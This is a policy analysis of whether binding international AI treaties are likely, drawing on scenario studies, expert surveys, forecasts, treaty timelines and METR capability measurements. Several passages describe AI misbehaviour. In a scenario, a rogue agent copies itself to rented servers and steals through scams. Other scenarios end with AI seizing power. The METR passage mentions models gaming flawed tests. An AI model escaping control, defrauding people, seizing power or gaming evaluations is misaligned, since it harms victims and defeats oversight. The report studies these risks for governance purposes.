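*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios year by year from mid-2025, so readers can see where rules appear and what happens to them.

In *The Plateau*, developers run short of good training data and progress flattens by late 2026. Talk of an AI arms race fades, and governments work towards a voluntary biosecurity framework through the OECD. In one ending, *A Bright Winter*, little more governance is needed. In the other, *Decentralised Mayhem*, researchers break the safeguards on a powerful open-weight model and automated hacking spreads. The United States, the EU and China rush through matching domestic laws against publishing very large open models, but the laws create no obligations between them, and the next AI summit attracts mostly Western countries.

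*Big AI* is about dependence on companies. By mid-2027, three American firms hold roughly 85% of the world market for advanced AI. In one ending, *Silicon Blackmail*, the EU tries to tighten its data protection rules and the firms threaten to cut services or leave. After months of talks, the EU weakens its proposals. Several US states then face the same threat over auditing rules. In the other ending, *The Agent Economy*, AI does an estimated 40% of American cognitive work by 2029, and politics is mostly about jobs and inequality.

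In *Diplomacy*, the scenario with a treaty, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000 through scams and theft before its developer shuts it down. Within months, governments hold a summit and start planning a UN monitoring agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the plans stay vague. In 2029, the American and Chinese leaders reach a more limited agreement. Both countries will keep developing AI internally, but they will prevent their companies from releasing more capable models and ban open-source models trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations.

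In *Licensed Utopia*, one branch of the story, researchers find a way to detect deception in AI systems and, six months later, a reliable method of correcting it. The United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries then sign a treaty that sets up a licensing regime for advanced AI and lets companies develop models only up to a set capability threshold. Licensed companies accept audits and on-site inspections by an enlarged IAEA and pay a 25% tax, which the treaty states share out by population and development needs. The parties review the threshold every year and can raise it by a supermajority. When a country outside the treaty tries to steal a licensed company's model, the parties temporarily suspend new licences and tighten security.

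In *Unstable Pause*, the safety research fails. The newest models no longer reason in readable text, and outside researchers cannot study them because the agreement forbids their release. Diplomats discuss chips that would report what they are used for, but nobody is sure they would be tamper-proof. In July 2031, the developer's chief executive asks a new US president to reconsider, and the administration approves a twelve-month "controlled pilot" inside classified data centres. Beijing does the same within days. Neither side withdraws from the agreement, but both now treat the pilots as a race for scientific advantage.

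Both endings start from the same incident and the same bilateral deal, and differ mainly in whether researchers learn to control the systems. Governments therefore reach a treaty in the ending where the technical danger has already shrunk, while the agreement weakens in the ending where the danger is growing. This is politically plausible, since governments find it easier to regulate something they understand, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes a treaty will make up for a failure of safety research.

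In *Arms Race*, the United States rejects a Chinese proposal for a pause on military AI because nobody could verify it. The scenario then ends in one of two ways. The first is war over Taiwan. In the second, *Multipolar World*, a nuclear standoff forces both sides into a truce, and the EU and several neutral countries place auditors in data centres and chip factories. After each new crisis, the two powers reluctantly give the monitors more authority. In *Take-off*, the last of the five scenarios, AI improves itself too quickly for diplomacy to have much influence. The scenario ends either with AI helping to run a de facto world government or with AI systems seizing power.

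Of the ten endings, only *Licensed Utopia* contains an agreement that clearly meets the think tank's definition of binding. This does not mean that such an agreement has a 10% chance of happening. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its scenarios likelihoods and decided against it.

### Scenarios for security officials and diplomats

Governments also commission scenarios to prepare their own staff. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, report on a workshop held in Ottawa in March 2025 by the Canadian think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office. About 30 people took part, among them intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The organisers combined five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers (many, two or one). That gives 30 possible worlds in 2030, of which they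 used five:

- *AI Stall*, in which AI barely improves but spreads everywhere.
- *Precarious Precipice*, in which AI advances quickly and remains mostly controllable, and a sudden jump in capability could come at any time.
- *Hypercompetition*, in which two or more actors control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly all mental tasks.
- *Hyperpower*, in which a single actor controls it.
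- *Rogue ASI*, in which nobody does.

These scenarios recommend that governments respond by creating international rules, but they don't predict that governments will. The recommendations include arms-control agreements among the leading AI powers and a worldwide ban on superintelligence until its risks are judged tolerable through a legitimate process. *Precarious Precipice* also explains why states might want to be bound. A country that adopts AI too slowly falls behind its rivals, and one that adopts it too quickly becomes vulnerable to failures it does not understand. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that any country could maintain a sensible level of adoption on its own, because its rivals face the same pressure.

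*The future(s) of global governance* (2023), from the EU-funded research project GLOBE, sets out four scenarios for the world in 2035 and derives a scenario for global governance from each. It applies them to trade, security, climate change and finance; AI is not its subject. In this approach, governance follows from the wider state of the world, so an AI treaty would depend heavily on general relations among the great powers. The business school Esade, in its account of the project, argues that assuming governance will follow past patterns has little strategic value when politics is so volatile.

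The following table compares the scenarios with the most detail about rules. It omits the OECD's grid and the GLOBE study because their categories are too broad to identify a single trigger or mechanism for AI.

| Scenario | Who holds power | What triggers change | What happens to rules, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Under a Texan Sun*, 2045 | Corporations with military AI | Companies displace states | Erosion: the states bound by treaties lose their power |
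| World state, 2045 | An elected world government | AI-enabled crises and autonomous weapons | Strengthening: a UN weapons ban, then direct control |
| *Decentralised Mayhem*, 2029 | Governments and sellers of cyber defence | Automated hacking with an open model | Strengthening at home: matching national laws, no treaty |
| *Silicon Blackmail*, 2029 | Three American companies | Dependence on their services | Erosion: companies threaten to leave and lawmakers retreat |
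| *Licensed Utopia*, 2032 | Treaty states and a few licensed companies | A rogue AI agent, then a safety breakthrough | Strengthening: licences, audits and inspections |
| *Unstable Pause*, 2031 | The United States and China | The same rogue agent, but no breakthrough | Erosion: both governments make exceptions for themselves |
| *Multipolar World*, 2029 | The United States, China and the EU | A nuclear standoff over Taiwan | Strengthening: monitors gain authority after each crisis |
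| *Precarious Precipice*, 2030 | Many companies and states | Fast and uneven adoption of AI | Left open: joint limits are a recommendation |

### Do binding rules slow AI down?

The scenario studies include every combination of strict or weak rules with fast or slow AI progress. *Licensed Utopia* has a strict treaty, and world economic growth still reaches 7% a year. *Beyond Tomorrow* (2026), a set of scenarios for 2050 by the consultancy BCG, also includes a world with strict global standards and exceptional productivity growth. In *A Bright Winter*, technical limits keep progress slow, and there are hardly any binding rules. In *Take-off*, AI development is unrestrained and there is no treaty.

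Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. The Centre for Future Generations counts an agreement as binding only if it also restricts the development of AI. The *AI & Society* article classifies scenarios by the form that cooperation takes, regardless of what the rules require. A treaty obliging states to accept each other's safety tests would be binding, but it would help AI products spread faster. Trade agreements similarly bind governments to let more goods through.

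A rule can also slow one activity without slowing another. Under the bilateral agreement in *Unstable Pause*, the public gets no new models for more than two years, while research inside the companies speeds up. The lack of releases would make it look as though AI development had stopped.

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* avoids the confusion by putting the pace of AI and the coherence of regulation on separate axes. In its "governed acceleration" scenario, countries bring their rules closer together and supervise products throughout their use. In "regulatory retrenchment", an incident leads to higher approval thresholds and defensive habits. Regulation becomes stricter in both scenarios, but only the second centers on holding AI back.

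Binding rules take a long time to make, as the Kyoto Protocol showed. But slow diplomacy does not mean that AI will develop slowly once a rule is in force, and rapid AI progress in the 2030s would not by itself show that states had failed to agree on binding rules.

### What scenarios are worth as evidence

A scenario can show that a chain of events is conceivable and what it would involve. It is weak evidence that the events will happen, because its assumptions already contain so much of the outcome. For example, Özcan and colleagues list among the starting assumptions of *Diplomacy* that a crisis leads to international cooperation and that public concern pushes governments to act. The summit and the treaty follow fairly naturally from these assumptions, so the scenario does not test whether a real incident would have the same effect.

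The political steps also go very smoothly. In *Licensed Utopia*, states debate the treaty for about a year, sign it in 2031 and, with no ratification step, are reviewing its first year of operation by September 2032. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires far less of its parties, yet it was still not in force two years after it opened for signature. Under the treaty in the story, the United States and China also accept foreign inspectors in their most valuable companies.

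The number of studies that include an outcome is also a poor guide to how likely it is. Writers choose scenarios that will be useful to their audience, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they favoured extreme cases because governments neglect them. They considered human control of superintelligence highly unlikely, but included it as a scenario because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. The studies are also not independent. Cass-Beggs and da Mota were both among the 20 experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations, and Cass-Beggs used to run strategic foresight at the OECD. If three of these studies agree that a crisis comes before cooperation, that may reflect discussion among the same people more than three separate findings.

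*Excluded futures*, a paper on global sustainability, makes the opposite criticism of older scenario work, that it is biased towards continuity. It recalls that the Global Scenario Group, formed in 1995, had divided the future into three broad paths: the present order continues, it breaks down, or society transforms itself. AI scenarios do consider disruption. The Centre for Future Generations even calls non-disruptive AI futures unlikely, although it declined to assign probabilities to its scenarios.

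A vivid story may also influence policy more than its evidence warrants. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) analyses manifesto-style texts about AI and finds that each contains its own assumptions about risk and about how much control people have. It warns that such narratives enter policymaking and crowd out other ways of governing AI. The criticism applies less directly to scenario sets, which offer several futures, than to manifestos, which argue for one. But a set in which every treaty follows a disaster could still persuade officials that negotiating earlier is pointless.

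The speed of AI progress is the most obvious problem for scenario studies meant to stay useful for years. *The Plateau* requires progress to flatten by late 2026, which did not happen, so its timeline has already failed. The Ottawa organisers defined a stall as AI in 2030 being similar to AI in 2025, but the written scenario in their 2026 report moved the comparison year to 2026. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* admits that its own African scenarios underestimated the pace. Climate researchers have the same worry about the socioeconomic pathways behind their long-term projections, and the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) warns that AI could quickly make today's scenarios obsolete.

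A wrong date matters less in a scenario than in a forecast. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that their study could have used 2027 or 2035 instead of 2030. That would change the likelihood of each level of capability, but not the levels themselves or the problems that come with them. This is also the best reason for using scenarios that end in 2032 to think about 2040. *Unstable Pause* describes how two rivals might undermine an agreement without leaving it, which they could do in any decade.

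Scenario writers generally defend their work as a way to test plans. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes scenarios as a tool for finding a course of action that works under a range of future conditions, and says they are not predictions. The Atlantic Council's *Three worlds in 2035* has a similar purpose of understanding how today's choices could make the world of 2035 better or worse.

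In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations applies such a test to the EU by comparing the AI Act with the risks in the paper's five scenarios. It finds that many of these risks, including defence, labour market disruption and the concentration of power, lie outside the Act's scope. It also warns that the Act may commit institutions to a regulatory path that does not fit how AI develops. Readers can check both points against the text of the law, and neither depends on any of the scenarios coming true.

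Negotiators could test a draft treaty in the same way. Suppose it limits the computing power used to train any model. In *Multipolar World*, the monitors worry that more efficient methods will allow dangerous training in small hidden facilities, and such training could stay below a fixed limit on computing power. A limit on what models can do, as in *Licensed Utopia*, would avoid that problem, but someone would have to test the models. In *Unstable Pause*, outside researchers cannot do this because they have no access to unreleased models. The negotiators could reasonably decide that the treaty should give independent testers a right of access, even without knowing which of these futures was most likely.

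## What do surveyed experts expect?

Scenario writers mostly decline to say how likely their scenarios are. Other researchers have asked experts what they expect, and the answers are fairly pessimistic about binding rules. Most of the foreign-policy experts who answered a large American survey in 2026 think that AI governance will be fragmented in 2035. Users of a forecasting platform have put the chance that the United States and China will both be party to an AI treaty by 2035 at about one in four. Nobody in either group has a track record on ten-year questions about AI treaties.

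### Foreign-policy experts on 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, collected 362 responses to its questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order* between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how coherent or fragmented they expected international AI governance to be by 2035. The questionnaire defined only the two ends of the scale. At 0, all major countries follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms, and at 100, each major country runs its own competing framework.

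CFR reversed the slider's coding for its charts, so a higher published score means more coherence. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a mean of 32 and a median of 29 on the reversed scale, equivalent to 68 and 71 on the slider respondents saw. More than 80% of the reversed scores were below 50, and 52% were below 30.

The scores show that few respondents expect anything close to common rules with enforcement. A score of 32 does not mean a 32% chance of a treaty. A respondent could reasonably choose 32 because they expect a strict agreement between two countries that everyone else ignores, or because they expect fifty countries to ratify a convention with no enforcement.

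CFR also asked how many actors would be able to build frontier AI. Respondents were split, with 46% expecting the capability to stay with two or three actors and 54% expecting it to spread to dozens. Only 10% chose a score near the middle of the scale. Brandt and Segal suggest that one camp expects progress to keep depending on ever more data and computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make frontier models cheap. Dozens of developers, some of them not states, would be much harder to bind by treaty than two or three governments.

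The narrow majority expecting diffusion is due to the oldest respondents. Only 32% of those aged 65 or over expected concentration, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 61% of those aged 35 to 49. About 57% of all respondents aged 35 to 64 expected concentration, so a younger sample would probably have produced a majority expecting it.

### Who might bring about a binding regime

The survey asked what would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035. More respondents chose a US–China bilateral agreement than any other option. Respondents also saw the EU as an important driver. Because the question assumed that a framework would emerge, even respondents who thought this almost impossible had to pick a driver, so the answers do not measure how likely a framework is. In their shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the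 Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal call a US–China agreement a dim prospect.

The American and Chinese leaders met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The survey was open at the time, so its published averages combine answers given before and after the meeting.

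The shorter article also overstates one finding. It says more than 70% of respondents consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change, but CFR asked how much an accident would change governance if it happened within three years, not how likely it was to be the trigger. More than 70% said an accident would make governance more coherent, and more than 70% said the same of a binding treaty. A sizeable minority did not think even a binding treaty would do so, perhaps because they doubted that states would comply with it.

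Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to have kept pace with AI by 2035. Brandt and Segal's longer article describes this result as a judgment on the present, but the question was about 2035. The other 95% did not all predict failure, since the scale had a middle option, "neither lagging nor keeping pace".

These policy questions came in the third section of the survey. 237 people answered every section and 119 stopped after the first two, so the results on treaties and institutions come from roughly two thirds of the sample.

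CFR recruited respondents by emailing its own members and a network of foreign-policy institutes, and it does not present the sample as representative. Of the roughly 230 people who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America and 3% (about seven people) in East Asia and the Pacific. That is a serious gap, because the route to a treaty that respondents favoured depends on China. Of those who gave an age, 41% were 65 or older. 73% of respondents rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, while 39% said the same of technical developments in AI.

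### What a European panel wanted and what it expected

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a smaller European study, asked experts separately what they wanted and what they thought would happen. It used a variant of the Delphi method. In a standard Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again, so that their views can converge without open debate. The variant, called a policy Delphi, is meant to bring out the range of opinion and the reasons for disagreement.

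Of the 203 people invited from universities, think tanks, industry and the EU institutions, 22 replied in the first round, in April and May 2024: eight academics, seven people from think tanks and campaign groups, five EU policymakers and two people from industry. The second round, in May and June, drew 19 replies, 12 of them from people who had answered the first, for a total of 29 participants. The article appeared in December 2025, but the first round closed ten days before the Council of Europe adopted its AI convention.

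One statement in the first round was that "robust instruments of global AI governance" would exist by the end of the decade, through multilateral treaties or governance bodies. Participants rated its desirability and probability from 1 to 5. Eighteen of the 21 who rated its desirability called it desirable or very desirable, and the average rating was 4.38. Of the 22 who rated its probability, eight thought it unlikely or very unlikely, eight were neutral, and six thought it likely or very likely.

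Ojanen and colleagues found a gap between what the experts wanted and what they considered probable. The average probability rating was 2.91 on a scale where 3 is neutral, so the panel was closer to undecided than to pessimistic, and the paper's description of the perceived probability as low is a little strong. The panel was much surer that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, which 18 of the 22 experts thought likely or very likely.

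The wording also limits what the ratings show about binding rules. An expert thinking of a purely advisory UN body could have rated the statement likely without expecting any state to accept a legal duty. The panel also had no chance to reconsider its ratings. The second round had new questions and only a general account of the earlier results, so the ratings amount to a single poll of 22 people.

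In the second round, participants rated how important various forums could be for global cooperation. Work on technical standards scored 3.63 out of 5, international agreements and treaties 3.58, and broad cooperation through the UN 2.79. The treaty option again mixed binding and voluntary arrangements, because its examples included the Council of Europe alongside the OECD and the G7's Hiroshima Process. Participants were divided on this option, with six of the 19 giving it the top score and five giving it one of the two lowest.

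### Putting a number on a treaty

Slider positions and ratings from 1 to 5 cannot be converted into probabilities. Metaculus, an online platform, asks its users for probabilities, combines them, and scores them once the outcome is known. Its question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". A companion question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, requires only the two countries' signatures.

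| Question and date of the forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both party to a treaty (Metaculus, October 2024) | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both party to a treaty (Metaculus, mid-2025) | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both party to a treaty (Metaculus, August 2025) | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Both have signed a treaty (Metaculus, January 2025) | 35% | 59% | 71% |

Forecasters gave roughly twice the probability to the two countries signing a treaty as to their ratifying one. Taken at face value, the forecasts from late 2024 and early 2025 imply that if both countries sign by a given year, the chance that both will also have ratified by then is only a little better than even. That would fit the long delays between signature and ratification already seen with the Council of Europe's convention. But only 19 people had forecast on the signature question, and such a small group may simply have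 been inconsistent.

Between October 2024 and August 2025, the estimates for 2030 and 2035 fell while the estimate for 2040 rose. Forecasters may have come to think a treaty would take longer but was no less likely, though changes of five points could also be noise.

All these figures predate the Beijing meeting. In June 2026, Metaculus showed a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. The lower number does not show that forecasters had lost confidence, because this question has an earlier deadline and requires a limit on development, while a treaty that only monitored development would satisfy the older wording. Forecasters were more doubtful about a weapons treaty. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) showed a 5% chance that the country would sign a ban on lethal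 autonomous weapons before 2031.

Forecasters consider national restrictions much more likely than a treaty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments). In May and June 2026, the median member of each group gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Such a restriction would bind a company under one government's law but would not bind other governments.

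The question's exact wording mattered almost at once. On 12 June 2026, two days after the panel closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because the models had already been released. A treaty question could likewise resolve as "no" even if a secret understanding or an unsigned joint statement changed what both countries do.

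### Why ten-year forecasts deserve less weight

Small errors grow with the length of a forecast. Suppose the chance of a US–China treaty is the same every year. If it is 2%, the chance of getting one within ten years is about 18%, and within twenty years about 33%. If it is 4%, those figures become about 34% and 56%. Two forecasters who disagree by two percentage points about next year would therefore disagree by about 23 points about the next twenty. In reality, the yearly chance will change with governments, wars and the technology, so forecasters have to guess those changes too.

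Long-range forecasters also get very little feedback. People who make one-year forecasts can check the results and adjust, but someone forecasting 2045 may have retired by then. Even when the result is known, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was accurate. It takes well over a hundred independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose events happen 70% of the time from one whose events happen 60% of the time, and there will never be that many US–China AI treaties. Metaculus users gave a 1% chance to a treaty by the start of 2025, and none came, but that was an easy forecast and provides almost no support for their 42% by 2040.

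In a 2023 study, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political judgment, and his co-authors scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders, where accuracy fell faster. Long-range forecasting can therefore have some value, at least for things that change slowly and have a long history to learn from. AI treaties, however, have almost no history, and the technology they would govern changes quickly.

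Even economic forecasts, which rest on far better data, have been badly off over shorter periods. Lipsky and Yin note in the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) that before 2020 Bloomberg Economics expected China's economy to overtake America's by the early 2030s. By 2023 it had moved the date to the mid-2040s. In 2019 the International Monetary Fund projected American growth of 1.6% for 2024, but the actual figure was 2.8%.

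The Atlantic Council's annual surveys of strategists also show a shift in political expectations. Over three successive surveys, the share who expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years rose from 50% to 65% to 70%. The respondents and the ten-year window differed each time, so individuals may not have changed their minds. More than half of CFR's respondents thought a US–China conflict would fragment AI governance, so any forecast of a treaty for 2035 has to account for the risk of conflict over Taiwan.

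*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. It is unclear how this should change forecasts about a treaty. Faster progress could frighten governments into an agreement sooner, or it could leave negotiators drafting limits for systems that companies have already surpassed.

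AI forecasters may help with part of the problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. Researchers still need to find out how far that success carries over to other kinds of questions, such as the conditional one CFR asked its respondents about what a serious accident would do to governance. None of these systems has existed long enough for a ten-year forecast to be scored.

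## How far do public institutions lag behind AI companies?

Few respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations' survey expected regulators and courts to keep pace with AI. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this the pacing problem, which he describes in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation".

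The lag is longest for treaties, which usually take more than four years from the first talks to entry into force. It can be much shorter for a single government. In June 2026 the United States ordered a company to withdraw two of the most capable AI models in the world, and the company had to comply the same day.

### Why regulators cannot simply act earlier

The pacing problem, in which law falls behind technology, is older than today's AI. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that technology was speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. He expected that some problems would fall under rules written for an earlier technology and others would have no meaningful oversight. The two broad remedies are to slow the technology or to speed up the law.

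Governments that try to speed up the law by regulating earlier face the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could change its course fairly easily, but they don't yet know what its effects will be. Once the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. The American Academy of Actuaries describes the first half of the dilemma as an "information problem". Regulators often wait because premature rules can regulate too much or too little, and the effort is wasted if the innovation soon fails.

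The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Act took more than three years to pass, and the Centre for Future Generations expects it to be difficult to amend. The EU has since postponed some of the Act's requirements.

The gap between companies and public institutions has at least four roughly measurable parts: time, money, expertise and information. They don't all close at the same speed. A parliament can vote more money in one budget, but a new agency needs years to build expertise and may need a new law before companies have to tell it anything.

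### Treaty years and AI months

The table gives the dates for five treaties that deal with dangerous technologies or shared global risks.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Adoption | Entry into force | Talks to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 17 years 1 month |
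| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
| High Seas Treaty | September 2018 | June 2023 | January 2026 | 7 years 4 months |
| Pandemic Agreement | February 2022 | May 2025 | Not yet | More than 4½ years so far |

The starting dates involve some judgment. Diplomats had discussed the high seas at the UN for more than a decade before formal negotiations opened in 2018. The Montreal Protocol looks quick partly because it added to the 1985 Vienna Convention, which had been under discussion since 1982. Counted from then, the ozone rules took seven years. The table also leaves out treaties that were never adopted, so it makes treaty-making look faster than it is.

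Some of the delay comes after negotiators have agreed on a treaty's text. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications to enter into force, and the High Seas Treaty needed 60. The Pandemic Agreement also needs 60, and states cannot sign it until the World Health Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens, which negotiators left for later. A lower threshold does not guarantee that a treaty will take effect quickly, as the Council of Europe's AI convention shows.

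The most widely used measure of the pace of AI is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs a model on those tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

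METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The newest measurement is from November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

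If a negotiation lasts for a time *T* and the horizon doubles every *d*, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) before the negotiators finish. Four years at one doubling every six months is eight doublings, and 2⁸ is 256. Four years is also a generous assumption, because of the four treaties in the table that are in force, only the Montreal Protocol took less. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

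| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in four years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, 2019 to 2025 | 7.4 | About 170-fold |
| 6 months | Round number for illustration | 8 | 256-fold |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 11.2 | About 2,300-fold |
| 3.6 months | Reported in November 2026 | 13.3 | About 10,000-fold |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 16.5 | About 90,000-fold |

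The lower rows should not be read as forecasts. Starting from a 40-hour working week, a 256-fold increase would give tasks that take one person about five years, and a 10,000-fold increase would give tasks that take about 200 years. It is unclear what a 200-year software task would be, or how anyone would test a model on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. This supports the estimate of the past trend, but small changes compound. Over four years, a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 10,000-fold growth, while one 10% longer gives about 4,500-fold and one 10% shorter gives about 29,000-fold.

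Past progress is a safer guide. METR estimates that the first GPT-4 model, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Less than four years later, AI reached a horizon of one 40-hour week, nearly 700 times as long. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks and its GPT-4 estimate could be off by a factor of two either way. Even so, the horizon has recently been doubling more than once every six months.

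### What the growth says about governing AI

Equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty, so a 256-fold longer horizon does not make AI 256 times more capable, let alone 256 times harder to govern. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons with a more flexible statistical model and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth since GPT-4 was within this easier 2-to-30-minute range.

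METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire with little background could do in two hours. Results from ordinary work are less impressive. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

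These objections concern how much AI can do at a given moment, but even much less capable AI would be a problem for treaty-makers if it were improving quickly. Naam does argue that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. If he is right, the gap in practical terms is widening more slowly than METR's figures suggest, but four months at one company is limited evidence.

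The growth matters most for rules that describe the technology. A treaty that listed dangerous capabilities, or set a limit based on the best models of the day, could be out of date before it entered into force. A duty to report serious incidents or admit inspectors would stay relevant much longer, because it applies to whatever the companies are building. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise bans toxic chemicals according to the purpose they are held for, so it covers poisons invented after it was written. The AI convention also avoids describing the technology, but it is vague as a result.

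The slow pace of treaties is a strong argument against putting technical detail in a treaty's main text, but a weaker one against having a treaty. The detail still has to be set out somewhere else, and whoever keeps it up to date will need money, staff and access to the models.

### Money and expertise

Public institutions have very little computing power. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) reports that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total as much as $740 billion, much of it for AI data centres.

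The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, is probably the best-resourced public body of its kind. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The four companies' capital spending equals that annual budget roughly every hour. The institute's American counterpart started with up to $10 million from Congress in 2024. The European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy officials as well as engineers.

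The spending ratio exaggerates how far public institutions lag, because checking a model costs far less than building one. A better benchmark is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does similar work in checking that states keep their commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It employs about 2,500 people. Not all of them work on inspections, but no public AI body comes close to that size. A large government could easily afford to match it, so public AI bodies are short of money mainly because of political priorities.

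Expertise is harder to buy. To test each model, METR sets up software that lets the model use tools, tries this setup on a small group of tasks, and then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers have to look for cases where the model scored well by exploiting a flaw in the test. The process takes at least one to two weeks, and METR has skipped some notable releases because its capacity is limited.

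The tests also become less useful as models improve. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them. By May 2026 it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and the rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A public agency that had to certify models against a treaty limit would face the same difficulty, and lawyers on both sides would dispute its results. It would have to keep paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on new tasks to find out how hard the tasks are.

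Outside a few rich countries, there is often nobody to do such work. The UN's scientific panel on AI published its preliminary report in July 2026. The panel found that 118 countries take no part in the major discussions on AI governance and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). A country in this position could ratify an AI treaty but have no means of judging whether the countries with the leading companies were complying.

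### What governments learn only from companies

According to IPS, the panel also found that 91% of notable AI models come from the private sector, and that the United States has 75% of the 500 largest known computing clusters and China 15%. A few firms in two countries therefore hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI. Governments learn it when a company publishes something, agrees to a test, or has to report by law. Even Naam's argument against METR's chart depends on figures that OpenAI and Google chose to release.

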